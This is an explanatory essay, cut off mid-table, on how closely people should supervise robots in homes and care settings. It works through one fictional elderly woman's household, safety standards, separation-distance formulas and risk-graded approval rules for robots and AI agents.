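# How closely people should supervise robots in homes and care settings

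## What supervising a home robot involves, and what makes an action consequential

Robots that work in homes and care settings move among people, handle their belongings and carry cameras through their rooms. Supervising such a robot can mean steering it, approving its actions, watching it or later reviewing what it did. The supervisor may be the user, a relative, a member of the care staff or a remote operator. A remote operator, usually an employee of the robot's maker, sees through the robot's cameras and can steer it from elsewhere. How much supervision an action needs depends on how near the robot is to people, what it handles, what it sees and how much the place changes from day to day. People who have thought hard about how much is needed disagree considerably.

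In a fictional example, an 82-year-old woman with unsteady balance and mild memory loss lives in a small house. A carer visits in the mornings, and for most of the rest of the day the woman is alone with a wheeled robot that has one arm. The robot brings her a mug of tea and her evening pills, sorts the post, and steadies her as she stands up from her chair. Her daughter lives an hour away and has the robot's app on her phone.

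Few homes have a machine that can do all this. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), put 2025 sales of consumer robots at almost 34.2 million units, up 37 percent. Most of these probably clean floors or mow lawns, since a year earlier the federation had named such domestic machines as by far the largest consumer group. The 37 percent rise implies sales of about 25 million in 2024, but the earlier release gave close to 20 million, and the federation warns against comparing one year's report with another's. Sales of professional service robots, which include delivery, guidance, telepresence and commercial cleaning machines, came to almost 250,000 units, nearly half of them for transport and logistics. Sales of full-size humanoids, those taller than 140 cm, came to about 7,000, and the federation says most of their current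 uses are specialised and often need a human teleoperator. Reuters, in *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026), reported that the humanoid count leaves out consumer models and that many buyers were research institutions or companies generating data to improve AI models. The count therefore doesn't show how many humanoids work in private homes.

### What makes an action consequential

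How consequential an action is depends on how severe the result could be, whether anyone can undo it, how quickly the harm would happen, and who would be harmed.

The most obvious thing that makes an action consequential is how severe the harm could be. If the robot drops a mug of lukewarm tea, someone wipes the floor. If it brings the wrong pills, the person who takes them may end up in hospital. The robot makes much the same movement in both cases, with an object of much the same size, and the difference in severity comes entirely from what the object is for. Robots can be poor at judging the consequences of their actions. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the risks from AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the example of a humanoid that fails to work out that a full glass of milk will not stay put on a tilted table. The survey also points out that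 such systems can cause immediate physical damage more easily than software that only runs on a screen.

Sorting the post shows why severity alone is a bad guide. A letter in the wrong pile takes the daughter a minute to fix at the weekend. If the robot puts a hospital letter in the recycling on the morning of collection, nobody can get it back, and a woman with memory loss may not know it ever came. The robot has only handled paper, but a missed appointment could matter more than broken mugs.

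How quickly harm happens determines whether a person can step in. A lost letter takes weeks to cause harm. Depending on the medicine, a wrong dose may leave someone minutes or hours to notice the open box and ring a pharmacist. If the robot's arm gives way while it is steadying the woman, she is on the floor in about a second. Steadying her is the hardest of the four jobs because a fall can break her hip, a severe injury that may never fully mend, and the fall happens faster than most people could react.

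It also matters who a mistake would harm. Here it is mostly the woman, though the carer can trap a hand between the arm and the chair. Some harms affect people who never agreed to the robot, since its cameras record the carer at work and the letters it reads contain other people's names and affairs. Perlo and colleagues argue that a robot's mobility and range of sensors allow it to collect far more data without informed consent than a fixed camera or microphone can. They add that it remains unclear who is liable when a highly autonomous machine causes harm. The supervisor and the person at risk may also be different people, as when a remote operator approves the wrong pill box for someone else.

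These four parts can't simply be combined into a single score. A household that considered only severity would overlook the post, and one that considered only speed would worry about the arm and forget the pills. Each part can also change with circumstances, as when the tea is scalding.

### Five forms of supervision

In direct control, also called teleoperation, a person steers the robot's movements throughout the task. She can prevent any robot error she sees coming, because the robot goes only where she sends it, but her own slips and a lagging video link can cause other errors. Direct control also occupies one person for the whole task. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, an interview study about workplace robots, contrasts a fully teleoperated robot, which needs someone's input from start to finish, with a delivery robot that takes orders at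 intervals and works without oversight in between. If a remote operator directly controls the household's robot, she also sees the woman's kitchen through the robot's moving camera while it makes the tea.

Approval before action, where the robot proposes an action and waits for consent, requires less of the supervisor. She can catch mistakes that show up in the proposal, such as choosing the morning pill box instead of the evening one, but not mistakes in execution, such as dropping the right box behind the sofa. She still has to be reachable and check every request properly, and the robot can't proceed until she answers. The wait is a nuisance for the mug task, and it makes approval nearly useless for steadying the mother, who is halfway out of the chair by the time the request reaches her daughter's phone.

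Under live monitoring, a person watches the robot act and can stop it. She can prevent harm only if she reacts in time and stopping is safe, which is far from certain when the woman already has her weight on the robot's arm. Watching is also hard when there is little else to do. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described how fifteen years of workplace automation had created more and more jobs whose holders had "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The report was about workplaces four decades ago, but the daughter watching the robot bring its four-hundredth mug is in much the same position.

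With on-call help, the robot acts alone and calls a person when it is stuck or unsure, so the supervisor has most of her day free. *Autonomy*, part of an online survey of research on human-robot interaction, describes a related measure called neglect tolerance, which is how long people can leave a robot to itself. A long neglect tolerance makes on-call help affordable because one person can then look after many robots. But the supervisor can prevent only the errors that the robot flags. If it is fully confident but takes the wrong box, it won't call her. When it does call, she has to work out what is happening in a room she wasn't watching, perhaps while the woman waits there.

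In periodic review, a person checks records of the robot's actions afterwards, at set intervals or after an event. It is the weakest form of supervision for fast harms, because it can at most prevent the next accident, but it may be enough for slow ones. If the robot photographs each letter before sorting it, and the daughter looks through the photographs on Thursday evening, she can still ask the carer to pull the hospital letter out of Friday's recycling. Review takes little time, but it requires a record, which in this case raises a privacy concern because it contains an old woman's correspondence.

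A household should probably mix these forms of supervision. The daughter might approve the pills, review the post, and leave the tea unsupervised. None of the five forms helps much at the moment the arm gives way, unless someone is already standing next to the chair.

### Scales of autonomy, and why one number is too coarse

Engineers worked on this problem long before anyone sold home robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people on the surface control undersea vehicles and mechanical arms. A ten-level scale that came out of that work is still the usual reference, and *Autonomy* calls it the best and most widely cited description of levels of autonomy. Each level appears below with the closest form of supervision.

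| Level | What the computer does | Nearest form of supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything | Direct control |
| 2 | Lists all the possible actions | Direct control, with advice |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Direct control, with advice |
| 4 | Recommends one action | Direct control, with advice |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once the person consents | Approval before action |
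| 6 | Acts unless the person objects within a set time | Between approval and live monitoring |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Periodic review |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | Periodic review, if someone remembers to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its own rules call for it | Periodic review at the machine's discretion |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | None |

The match is loose in places. On-call help has no level of its own, because at level 9 the computer contacts the person only after it has acted, while a robot with on-call help contacts her before it continues. Live monitoring also fits badly, because the scale sorts arrangements by who decides and who is told afterwards, not by whether anyone is watching in the meantime. That omission may not have mattered much for an operator at a console, who was there anyway, but it matters a good deal in a house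 with one frail occupant.

Giving the whole robot a single level causes a bigger problem. Suppose the maker sells the household's robot as a level 6 machine. The robot then delays every mug of tea needlessly in case somebody objects. More dangerously, it goes ahead with the evening pills unless a woman with memory loss objects within, say, twenty seconds. *Autonomy* reports Miller and Parasuraman's conclusion that such scales work best when people apply them to each subtask separately, and that a level for a whole system is an average over everything it does.

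The same is true within a single job. To bring the pills, the robot drives to the cupboard, picks a box, carries it over and hands it to the woman. The daughter may want a say in which box it picks but not care about its route across the kitchen. If she has to approve the whole errand as one action, she has to approve many steps that don't need her input along with the one that does.

In *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) have the designer first decide what the robot is to do and in what surroundings, then which parts of the sensing, planning and acting it should take over, and how far. After that, the designer places the result on a scale from teleoperation to full autonomy and considers how the chosen level affects the people involved, for example how readily they accept the robot. Applied to the household, the framework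 gives a separate answer for each of the four jobs. It also lets the designer consider how consequential an action is at the start, when defining the task. The setting can change an answer too. For example, clutter and a new rug make a hallway harder for the robot to sense, even though the job has stayed the same.

Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, consider even the framework of Beer and colleagues too narrow, because in their view it treats autonomy as one dimension, the level of human involvement. Of the 500 research papers they reviewed, 235 stated or implied a definition of robot autonomy, and another 238 used the word only as a label. In 178 of the 235, the definition was what they call operational, meaning how little the human operator intervenes while the robot runs. Because definitions vary, one study can report that more autonomy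 makes people trust a robot more while another reports the opposite. Kim and colleagues suggest that both may be right, because one seems to have measured how little people intervened and the other how much thinking the robot appeared to do.

Their own taxonomy has six forms of autonomy. It is useful for supervision because it separates how involved the operator is from how much the robot does towards a goal. Many older models assume that the two trade off exactly, so that 90 percent human involvement leaves 10 percent for the robot. Kim and colleagues treat them as independent. A drone swarm typically does a great deal by itself while its operator stays closely involved, whereas a teleoperated robot does almost nothing without its operator. So a more capable robot does not automatically need less supervision. The steadying arm could skilfully correct its own grip many times a second, and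 the carer might still have good reason to stand beside it with a hand on the woman's back.

*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of human-robot collaboration in clinical care, argues that a single autonomy label can hide important differences in human oversight. It recommends that developers report four things separately: what the robot can sense, plan or carry out; what the AI can recommend; how far the work can proceed without continuous input; and who sets the goals, approves high-risk actions, can override the system and remains accountable. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a systematic review of robots that assist people mainly through social interaction, also examines autonomy function by function, to see which kinds of sensing and acting researchers usually automate and which they leave to a person.

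Robots with adjustable autonomy exist, at least in the laboratory. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* describes a system that lets people direct robots around a kitchen using their gaze and EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. At the lowest setting, the user guides the robot's movement through the room, selects each object and commands each action. At the middle setting, the user picks a landmark and the robot drives there by itself. At the highest, the user chooses a food or drink and the robot does the rest. The setting can depend on the task or the user's preference, so using a different level for each job looks technically feasible, though this is little help in deciding which level a job should have.

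A single number does have the advantage of being easy to remember. A buyer can compare two robots in a shop, and a carer who visits six houses a day can learn what "level 5" means. Twenty separate settings in an app are more precise, but quite likely nobody will look at them after the first week. Any scheme that sets supervision job by job has to stay simple enough for the household to use.

### Five views and four questions

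There are five main views on how to set the level.

- Safety should rest first on limits built into the machine, such as caps on speed and force and a protective stop, an automatic halt that the robot's own safety system triggers, because these work whether or not anyone is watching.
- People should grade the rules by the action, so that the robot fetches tea freely but waits for consent before it hands over pills.
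- The robot should estimate how unsure it is and call a person only when its doubt passes some threshold.
- A robot should begin under close supervision and get more freedom as its record of safe work grows.
- The person who lives with the robot should choose the level herself, since the home and most of the risk are hers.

These views overlap, and a sensible person could hold two or three of them at once. They part on four questions.

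One question is whether a supervisor can catch an error in time. The catch rate measures this as the share of harmful errors that a supervisor notices and prevents. If the rate is high, approval rules and close watching are worthwhile, but if it is low, the case for limits built into the machine is much stronger. Another question is how much supervision reduces privacy and dignity, since anyone who watches the robot steady a woman is also watching her.

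Another question is whether anyone can know the consequences of an action in advance. Graded rules rely on this being at least roughly possible, and a robot that asks only when it is unsure has to recognise risky moments for itself. The last question is who has the duty to supervise and who is accountable when supervision fails. In the example household, that could be the woman, her daughter, the carer's employer or the maker. Of these, only the woman is in the house when the robot brings the pills at nine in the evening.

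## The case for limits built into the machine

Safety engineers tend to plan for times when nobody is watching. A robot's moving arm can hurt someone within a few tenths of a second, and a supervisor usually needs longer than that to notice the problem, work out what it is and press a button. The engineers conclude that limits on the robot's weight, speed and force, along with protective stops, have to keep people safe whether or not anyone is supervising. They may still want supervision for other reasons.

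Built-in limits also constrain the supervisor, since a cap on a robot arm's speed still applies when a remote operator pushes the joystick too far. They work as well on the four-hundredth mug a robot lifts as on the first, while a supervisor's attention often fades. And a bumper that cuts the motor on contact needs no camera, so nobody has to look into a resident's kitchen.

### The order in which engineers reduce risk

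The standard for machines like the woman's robot is ISO 13482 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2014). It sets requirements for safe design, protective measures and information for the user, and machinery engineers take these steps in that order. Safe design could mean a lid on the mug of tea, rounded edges and a motor too weak to crush a finger. Protective measures address the remaining hazards, for example with sensors that slow the arm when someone comes close. The maker turns to warnings and manuals last. BSI, the British standards body, gives maximum weight limits as an example of such a warning in its consumer brochure on the standard.

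Supervision mostly belongs to the last step, because a maker can usually ask for it only through instructions. ISO requires the maker to evaluate the risk that remains after safe design and protective measures, and to prove it is acceptable. On a strict reading, the maker can't build a dangerous arm and rely on an instruction in the manual for the daughter to watch it. That seems sensible in a house where the main user may not remember the manual.

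According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, the newest standard for factory robots puts very weak robots, which pose no significant hazard, in a separate class with lighter requirements for their control systems.

### Keeping distance and limiting force

Engineers have two main strategies for a robot that works near people. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot tracks the person and slows down as she approaches, so that it can always stop before they touch. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch her but has to move gently enough to do no harm.

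ISO 13482 uses zones around a robot to keep it at a distance from people. The robot's sensors detect people in a monitored zone. If someone enters the safeguarded zone, the robot responds, for example by slowing down or changing its path. If they enter the protective stop zone, it stops. The zones can change as the robot moves, so it may need more room with an arm outstretched than with the arm folded.

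For force limiting, *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) gives a formula that turns a limit on force into a limit on speed:

top speed = (largest allowed force ÷ √stiffness of the body part) × √(1 ÷ robot's mass + 1 ÷ body part's mass)

A forehead is stiffer than a thigh, so the robot has to move more slowly near heads. The formula also shows why engineers care about the robot's weight. If the body part has an effective mass of 40 kg, a robot arm with 16 kg of moving mass may go only a little over half as fast as one with 4 kg.

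The danger also depends on whether the person can move away. A robot arm that bumps someone in the middle of a room pushes them back, but the same arm can trap their hand against a worktop and keep pressing. ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), the standard for factory robot installations, lists limits for both kinds of contact in an annex. That annex is only guidance, whereas the annex on separation distance is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard.

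### How much distance is enough

The distance rule comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO has since incorporated most of its requirements into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out the terms of the calculation, which in words is:

required distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's braking distance + allowances

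The person keeps walking until the robot has stopped, so her speed counts for the whole period. The robot continues at full speed until it or its operator reacts, then travels a little further as it brakes. The allowances cover how far a hand can intrude before the sensor detects it, and errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Another machinery standard, ISO 13855, sets the approach speed at 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2 m/s for a reaching hand, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains. Suppose someone walks towards the woman's robot at 1.6 m/s while its arm moves towards that person at 0.5 m/s and takes 0.3 seconds to stop. The table compares a robot that reacts by itself in 0.1 seconds with a remote operator who takes one second.

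| | Robot reacts in 0.1 s | Remote operator reacts in 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 1.3 = 2.08 m |
| Arm moves before braking | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 m |
| Arm moves while braking | 0.08 m | 0.08 m |
| Distance needed, without allowances | about 0.8 m | about 2.7 m |

Many kitchens and bathrooms don't have 2.7 metres of clear floor. An operator who sees the room through a lagging video link also probably needs more than one second. The person and the arm approach each other at a combined 2.1 metres per second, so each extra second adds another 2.1 metres.

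Slowing the arm down doesn't make up for the remote operator's reaction time. In the second the operator takes to react, the person walks 1.6 metres, however slowly the arm is moving. To satisfy the rule, the arm would have to stop before anyone came within 1.6 metres, so it could never hand anyone a mug. For the robot that reacts in 0.1 seconds, the same limit is 16 centimetres plus the allowances.

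Even when a robot's user is an 82-year-old with poor balance, it isn't safe to assume a slow walking speed, because her carer, a visiting grandchild, and the woman herself when she stumbles can all move faster. ISO 13482 does tell makers to consider whether figures like 1.6 m/s suit the intended users, especially elderly people and children. At 0.6 m/s, the distances fall to about 0.4 metres for the robot and 1.4 metres for the operator. The choice of speed can matter a lot even on a workbench. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumed 0.8 m/s because its workspace was small, and calculated a distance of 0.35 metres. At 1.6 m/s, the same calculation gives about 0.53 metres.

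The distance also grows as conditions get worse. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot moving at 1 m/s that needs 1.90 metres between itself and a person, including allowances. If the person is 2 metres away, that leaves 10 centimetres to spare. Heat, wear, a heavier load or a dirty sensor can make the robot react or brake more slowly, and in the paper's example such changes leave it 86 centimetres short. Technicians in a factory might notice this, but the woman's robot may go for months with cooking grease on its sensors.

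Distance keeping can also make a robot very slow. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) simulated an industrial arm that repeatedly picked up and put down objects while recorded human movements played out nearby. Under the standard distance rule, the arm ran at an average of 15 percent of its planned pace and completed 41 cycles in a little over four hours. With a controller that predicted the person's movement and could steer around her, the arm completed 994 cycles but strayed from its planned path. Parma and colleagues warn that such detours can cause collisions with fixed objects, which are common in a cluttered living room. Their second controller reduced the average path error by 63 percent compared with the first. Better prediction could therefore recover some of the lost time, though Parma and colleagues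 tested it on a ceiling-mounted arm, not a robot that drives around a house.

### What the standards cover

The maker of the woman's robot can use the distance formula, but it can't claim that ISO 10218-2 covers her home. ISO excludes household products, healthcare, aids for physically impaired people and machines that lift people, and it assumes that everyone near the robot is a working adult. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218 and found that the newer edition of Part 1, which deals with the robot itself, describes its exclusions in much more detail.

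ISO 13482 is the closer fit. Its 2014 edition covers mobile servant robots (which fetch and carry), physical assistant robots (which support a person's own movements) and person carriers. It excludes toys, industrial robots, medical devices, flying robots and robots that travel faster than 20 km/h. The woman's robot belongs to the first two categories because it brings tea and steadies her, so its maker would have to deal with the hazards of both.

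The main weakness of the 2014 edition is its lack of numbers. ISO acknowledged that no exhaustive and internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits existed for collisions, and said that later editions might include fuller figures for groups such as children and elderly people. BSI's *ISO/TR 23482-2*, a guide to applying the standard, helps makers with close contact, but they still have to justify whatever force limit they choose for an 82-year-old. Pain may also be the wrong measure for her, because a push too soft to bruise a factory worker could still knock her over.

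A second edition is close to publication but apparently not out yet. In June 2026, ISO still listed it as a final draft in the approval phase. It will cover service robots in both personal and commercial use.

Robots that balance on legs need more than a protective stop, because stopping can itself be dangerous. The woman's wheeled robot stays upright if it loses power, but a humanoid may fall on her. Even an orderly stop is harder for a humanoid. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* points out that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing software and where it is in its stride, so engineers can only work from the worst time they have measured. The paper therefore presents its separation distance as a worst-case estimate and doesn't claim that it could be certified.

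ISO is writing a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, but only for industrial ones. In February 2026, ZDNet Korea reported a talk by Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group. She said the working group was drawing the scope carefully to avoid overlap with ISO 13482, which covers service robots, and with the standard for driverless industrial trucks. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part and hope to publish around May 2028. The division makes sense in theory because service robots already have a standard, but makers of home humanoids will have to rely on that standard for a hazard that another committee is still working out how to address in factories.

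### Jae-Seong Lee's criticism

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision of ISO 13482 leaves out the hardest part of the problem. In an IEEE Spectrum interview, *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that safety is not a fixed property of the machine, because the robot changes what the person does, which then changes what the robot perceives and does next.

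Suppose the woman gets used to the steadying arm and reaches for it whenever she stands up. One evening, she reaches for it while the robot is carrying her tea. She may fall even if the robot stays within every limit on speed and force, because its earlier help has changed her habits.

Lee accepts that ISO 13482 deals with risk assessment, and that related guidance acknowledges hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong decisions. But he objects that the standard has no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for hazards that come from the relationship between person and robot. He also asks whose gait the committee should treat as normal. Older adults are often the main intended users of care robots, yet according to the proposal he discusses, the working groups don't systematically include them. He fears that makers will build the committee's assumptions into their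 products before anyone else can question those assumptions, which will then be much harder to change. The slow pace of standards work supports his concern. The last revision of the factory standard took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

Lee's charge is narrower than it might sound, because the revision does include some tests. In the draft that ISO circulated for comment in 2024, most hazards, including wrong autonomous decisions, have their own heading for verification and validation. A binding annex also covers how well safety functions must perform. But the annexes' example evaluation methods are for braking distance and for robots that board lifts. These methods test how the machine moves and would not reveal that the woman had started to lean on it out of habit. On enforcement, Franklin says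 that standards aren't law but that companies have to comply when customers or regulators demand certification. EU machinery law can add further pressure.

The people who wrote the standard don't appear to have replied to Lee in public. They could say that nobody yet knows how to test a relationship, and that it would be foolish to delay limits on speed and force until somebody does. That is a good defence of the limits, but it doesn't explain why older people have so little say in setting them. The research behind the standards may also be lopsided. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety and paid less attention to standards or to social and ethical questions.

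### Steadying the woman, and bringing her pills

The engineers' approach works well for bringing tea. A light, slow arm with a lidded mug can probably bring four hundred mugs without hurting anyone, and no supervisor has to watch. Steadying the woman is harder because the robot has to touch her to hold her up, so it can't keep her safe by staying 0.8 metres away.

Limiting force helps only partly. A 60 kg woman weighs about 590 newtons. If the maker caps the arm's force at, say, 150 newtons, it can steady her but can't hold her when her knees give way. If the maker raises the cap, the arm can catch her but can also injure her. A lighter robot causes milder collisions but is easier to pull over. If she pulls sideways at a height of 90 centimetres, a 20 kg robot on a base half a metre wide tips over at about 55 newtons, roughly the weight of a full shopping bag. A 100 kg robot on the same base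 would take five times that force to tip.

ISO 13482 has a category for this kind of help, the restraint-free physical assistant, such as a powered walking aid. The user controls or stops the assistance by holding on or letting go. This works well for someone who can stand without help, but the woman may fall if she lets go. If a protective stop halted the arm when she was halfway out of the chair, she could also be worse off than if it had kept moving.

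A maker could instead design the arm to lock in place when it stops, so that it works like a grab rail. This limit would also be built into the machine, but it requires a heavy, rigid robot, and the same robot has to be light and yielding to handle the tea. The safest arrangement may be to let the robot steady her only when the carer is there.

A robot that carries the wrong pills can stay within every limit and still do serious harm. It carries the wrong box at the same speed and with the same grip as the right one, so no sensor that measures speed or force can detect the mistake. ISO accounts for the load in ISO 10218-2, which contrasts a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues, and ISO 13482 requires makers to consider the hazards of wrong decisions. But a cap on force doesn't protect against this kind of mistake.

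The engineers' own first step, designing the hazard out, offers a better answer. The robot could carry a locked dispenser that releases only the evening dose, so it never has to choose between boxes. This would remove most of the risk on an ordinary night, and no one would have to approve anything at nine o'clock. Someone still has to fill the dispenser, though, and if the carer puts the morning tablets in the evening slot, the robot will deliver the wrong tablets.

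## The case for approval rules graded by the action

People who favour graded rules want supervision to depend on what the robot is about to do, and they want someone to set the rules before it starts work. A speed limit, by contrast, is the same whether the robot is carrying tea or medication. Under graded rules, a woman's daughter and carer could sort the robot's jobs into three tiers by how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could put it right. The robot would do jobs in the lowest tier freely, need approval before each action in the middle tier, and leave the top tier to people.

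Some companies already run software this way. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes how the automation company Dayos set up an AI agent to handle its staff's IT requests. Dayos first scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, went into the lowest tier. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30 percent, such as failed connections between systems, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

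Households could easily forget to ask whether review is realistic. For a movement that is over in a second, it isn't.

### Singapore's framework and the Singapore Consensus

IMDA released its framework in January 2026 and updated it in May, according to *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The framework is for organisations that deploy AI agents, which plan and act over several steps towards a goal. It defines risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and impact depends partly on how reversible an action is. An agent that books a meeting for the wrong day can easily move it, but it can't take back an email to someone outside the company.

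IMDA names four triggers for human approval:

- High-stakes actions, such as final decisions in healthcare. In the woman's house, this would cover the pills.
- Irreversible actions, such as deleting data for good or making a payment. Putting a letter in the recycling on collection morning is close to this.
- Unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The robot might head for the front door at three in the morning.
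- Boundaries that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount. The woman might not want the robot to move her late husband's letters without asking.

The daughter can list the high-stakes and irreversible actions in advance, and her mother can add to the list. But nobody can foresee all the unusual actions, so the robot needs some way to detect them as they come up. Even fixed tiers therefore leave some judgement to the robot.

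IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, the organisation can require a written reason before the person approves or rejects. If nobody can be reached, the agent should by default not act. IMDA suggests tracking how often supervisors refuse and how long they take to answer, because someone who approves every request in two seconds probably isn't reading them.

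The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. In the report's principle on human oversight, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for human decisions at defined points, matched to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They repeat IMDA's four triggers and describe how companies apply similar ideas. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, combines approval before action with live monitoring. It requires the user's confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and live monitoring by the user on sensitive sites such as email, and it declines some high-risk tasks.

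Bengio and colleagues also report that, according to several AI companies, people who see too many requests start approving them without looking, so the check stops working. That is a reason to ask only about the actions that matter most. The principle also allows approval requirements to loosen as an agent proves reliable.

### What a robot with a body needs in addition

Both documents are about AI agents in general. IMDA's updated framework defines agentic AI systems as software systems, and its case studies include IT requests, payroll and recruitment, although Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems* presents the update as guidance for machines in the physical world. A robot maker could adopt the four triggers but would have to add several things.

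The maker has to decide what the robot does while it waits for approval. Software can usually leave a payment in a queue, but a robot may be holding a full mug over someone's lap when it asks. It needs a safe way to pause each job, such as putting the mug down first. Withholding an action can also do harm. If a daughter who approves her mother's evening pills is on a plane and the robot withholds them, her mother misses a dose, which for some medicines is as dangerous as taking a wrong one. The rule for the pills should name a second person to ask.

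Approval also gives less assurance about a physical action than about a computer command. A computer normally carries out the command an engineer approves, but a robot can still drop the evening box on the way after the daughter approves it.

Software approval tiers can be set by command, since "read" and "delete" have quite different effects. A robot's "pick up" may apply to a sponge or a bread knife, so the household has to grade the movement together with the object, and often with who is nearby. It then relies on the robot to recognise the object. If the robot mistakes the knife for a spoon, it will apply the wrong tier without warning.

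For enforcement, IMDA favors fixed limits on what an agent can reach over written instructions not to use something. The household equivalent is a locked knife drawer, which works even if the robot can't recognize a knife.

A robot's actions are also harder to undo than a software agent's. Bengio and colleagues describe a Google Cloud proposal to group an agent's actions into chunks that people can reverse as a unit. A robot can put a book back on the shelf, but it can't undo a spilled cup of tea or a broken hip. The maker can sometimes make a job reversible, for example by having the robot put unwanted post in a tray that the carer empties on Fridays.

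### When approval is worth the interruption

The tiers need a rule for where to draw the lines between them. For a given action, p is the chance that the robot makes a harmful error, and L is the loss that remains after people have repaired what they can. The supervisor catches a share c of these errors, and k is the loss from interrupting her.

If the robot acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks first, the household pays k every time, and the errors the supervisor misses still happen. The expected cost is then k + (1 − c) × p × L. Asking is cheaper when

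k + (1 − c) × p × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p × L × c > k

Requiring approval is worthwhile when the harm it prevents, on average, outweighs the interruption. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar comparison in negligence law, where courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm. The paper's definition of an AI agent includes robots.

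The numbers in the table are invented. The interruption costs €0.50, which is about 90 seconds of the daughter's time at €20 an hour.

| | Mug of tea | Evening pills | Steadying the woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful error (p) | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Loss (L) | €5 | €5,000 | €30,000 |
| Catch rate (c) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Expected harm without approval | €0.10 | €50 | €150 |
| Harm that approval prevents | €0.09 | €40 | €15 |
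| Harm that remains | €0.01 | €10 | €135 |
| Result | No approval | Approval | Approval alone is not enough |

Asking about the mug costs more than five times what it saves. Even a perfect supervisor could prevent only €0.10 of harm, so a better app or a more careful daughter wouldn't make asking worthwhile.

For the pills, the harm that approval prevents is worth 80 times the cost of the interruption. If the robot instead asked the woman herself, and her memory loss cut the catch rate to 0.3, approval would prevent only €15 of harm and leave €35. If the locked dispenser from the engineers' approach reduced the chance of a harmful error to 0.01 percent, approval would prevent about €0.40 of harm. That is less than the cost of asking, so the robot could bring the pills without approval.

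Steadying the woman passes the test, since €15 is more than €0.50, but most of the harm remains. Asking also costs far more than €0.50 when she is already halfway out of her chair. The formula only compares asking with not asking, so to decide whether the robot should steady her at all, the household has to compare the remaining harm with what would happen if the robot did nothing.

Putting an action in the top tier makes people safer only if someone or something else takes over the job. At Dayos, engineers do the work that the agent isn't allowed to do. In the woman's house, the carer can steady her in the morning, but nobody can in the evening. Withholding the robot's help is sensible if she waits for the carer or uses a grab rail. If she stands up unaided and has a 1 percent chance of falling, the expected harm is €300, twice as much as with the robot's unsupervised help.

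The formula also treats each request separately, so it overstates the value of approval. If the robot asked about ten mugs a day, the requests would prevent €0.90 of harm and cost €5 of the daughter's time. If they also made her careless and lowered her catch rate for the pills from 0.8 to 0.7, they would add another €5 of expected harm every evening. Unnecessary requests can therefore make the important ones less effective, though the size of this effect has to be measured.

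### Sharp, hot, medicinal and irreplaceable things

Most of a home robot's work involves handling objects, so a household would probably need a list roughly like this one.

| Object | Main danger | Possible rule in the woman's house |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp: knives, scissors | Cuts, especially when the robot hands them over | Withheld, in a locked drawer |
| Hot: kettles, pans, fresh tea | Scalds | Kettle and pans withheld; cooled tea with a lid free |
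| Heavy: full pots, large parcels | A crushed foot, or a robot that tips over | Free up to a weight limit, withheld above it |
| Fragile: glasses, plates | Breakage and shards | Everyday ones free |
| Medicinal: tablets, creams | Wrong medicine or dose | Approval, unless a dispenser makes the choice |
| Irreplaceable: photographs, a wedding ring | Permanent loss | Withheld, or approval each time |
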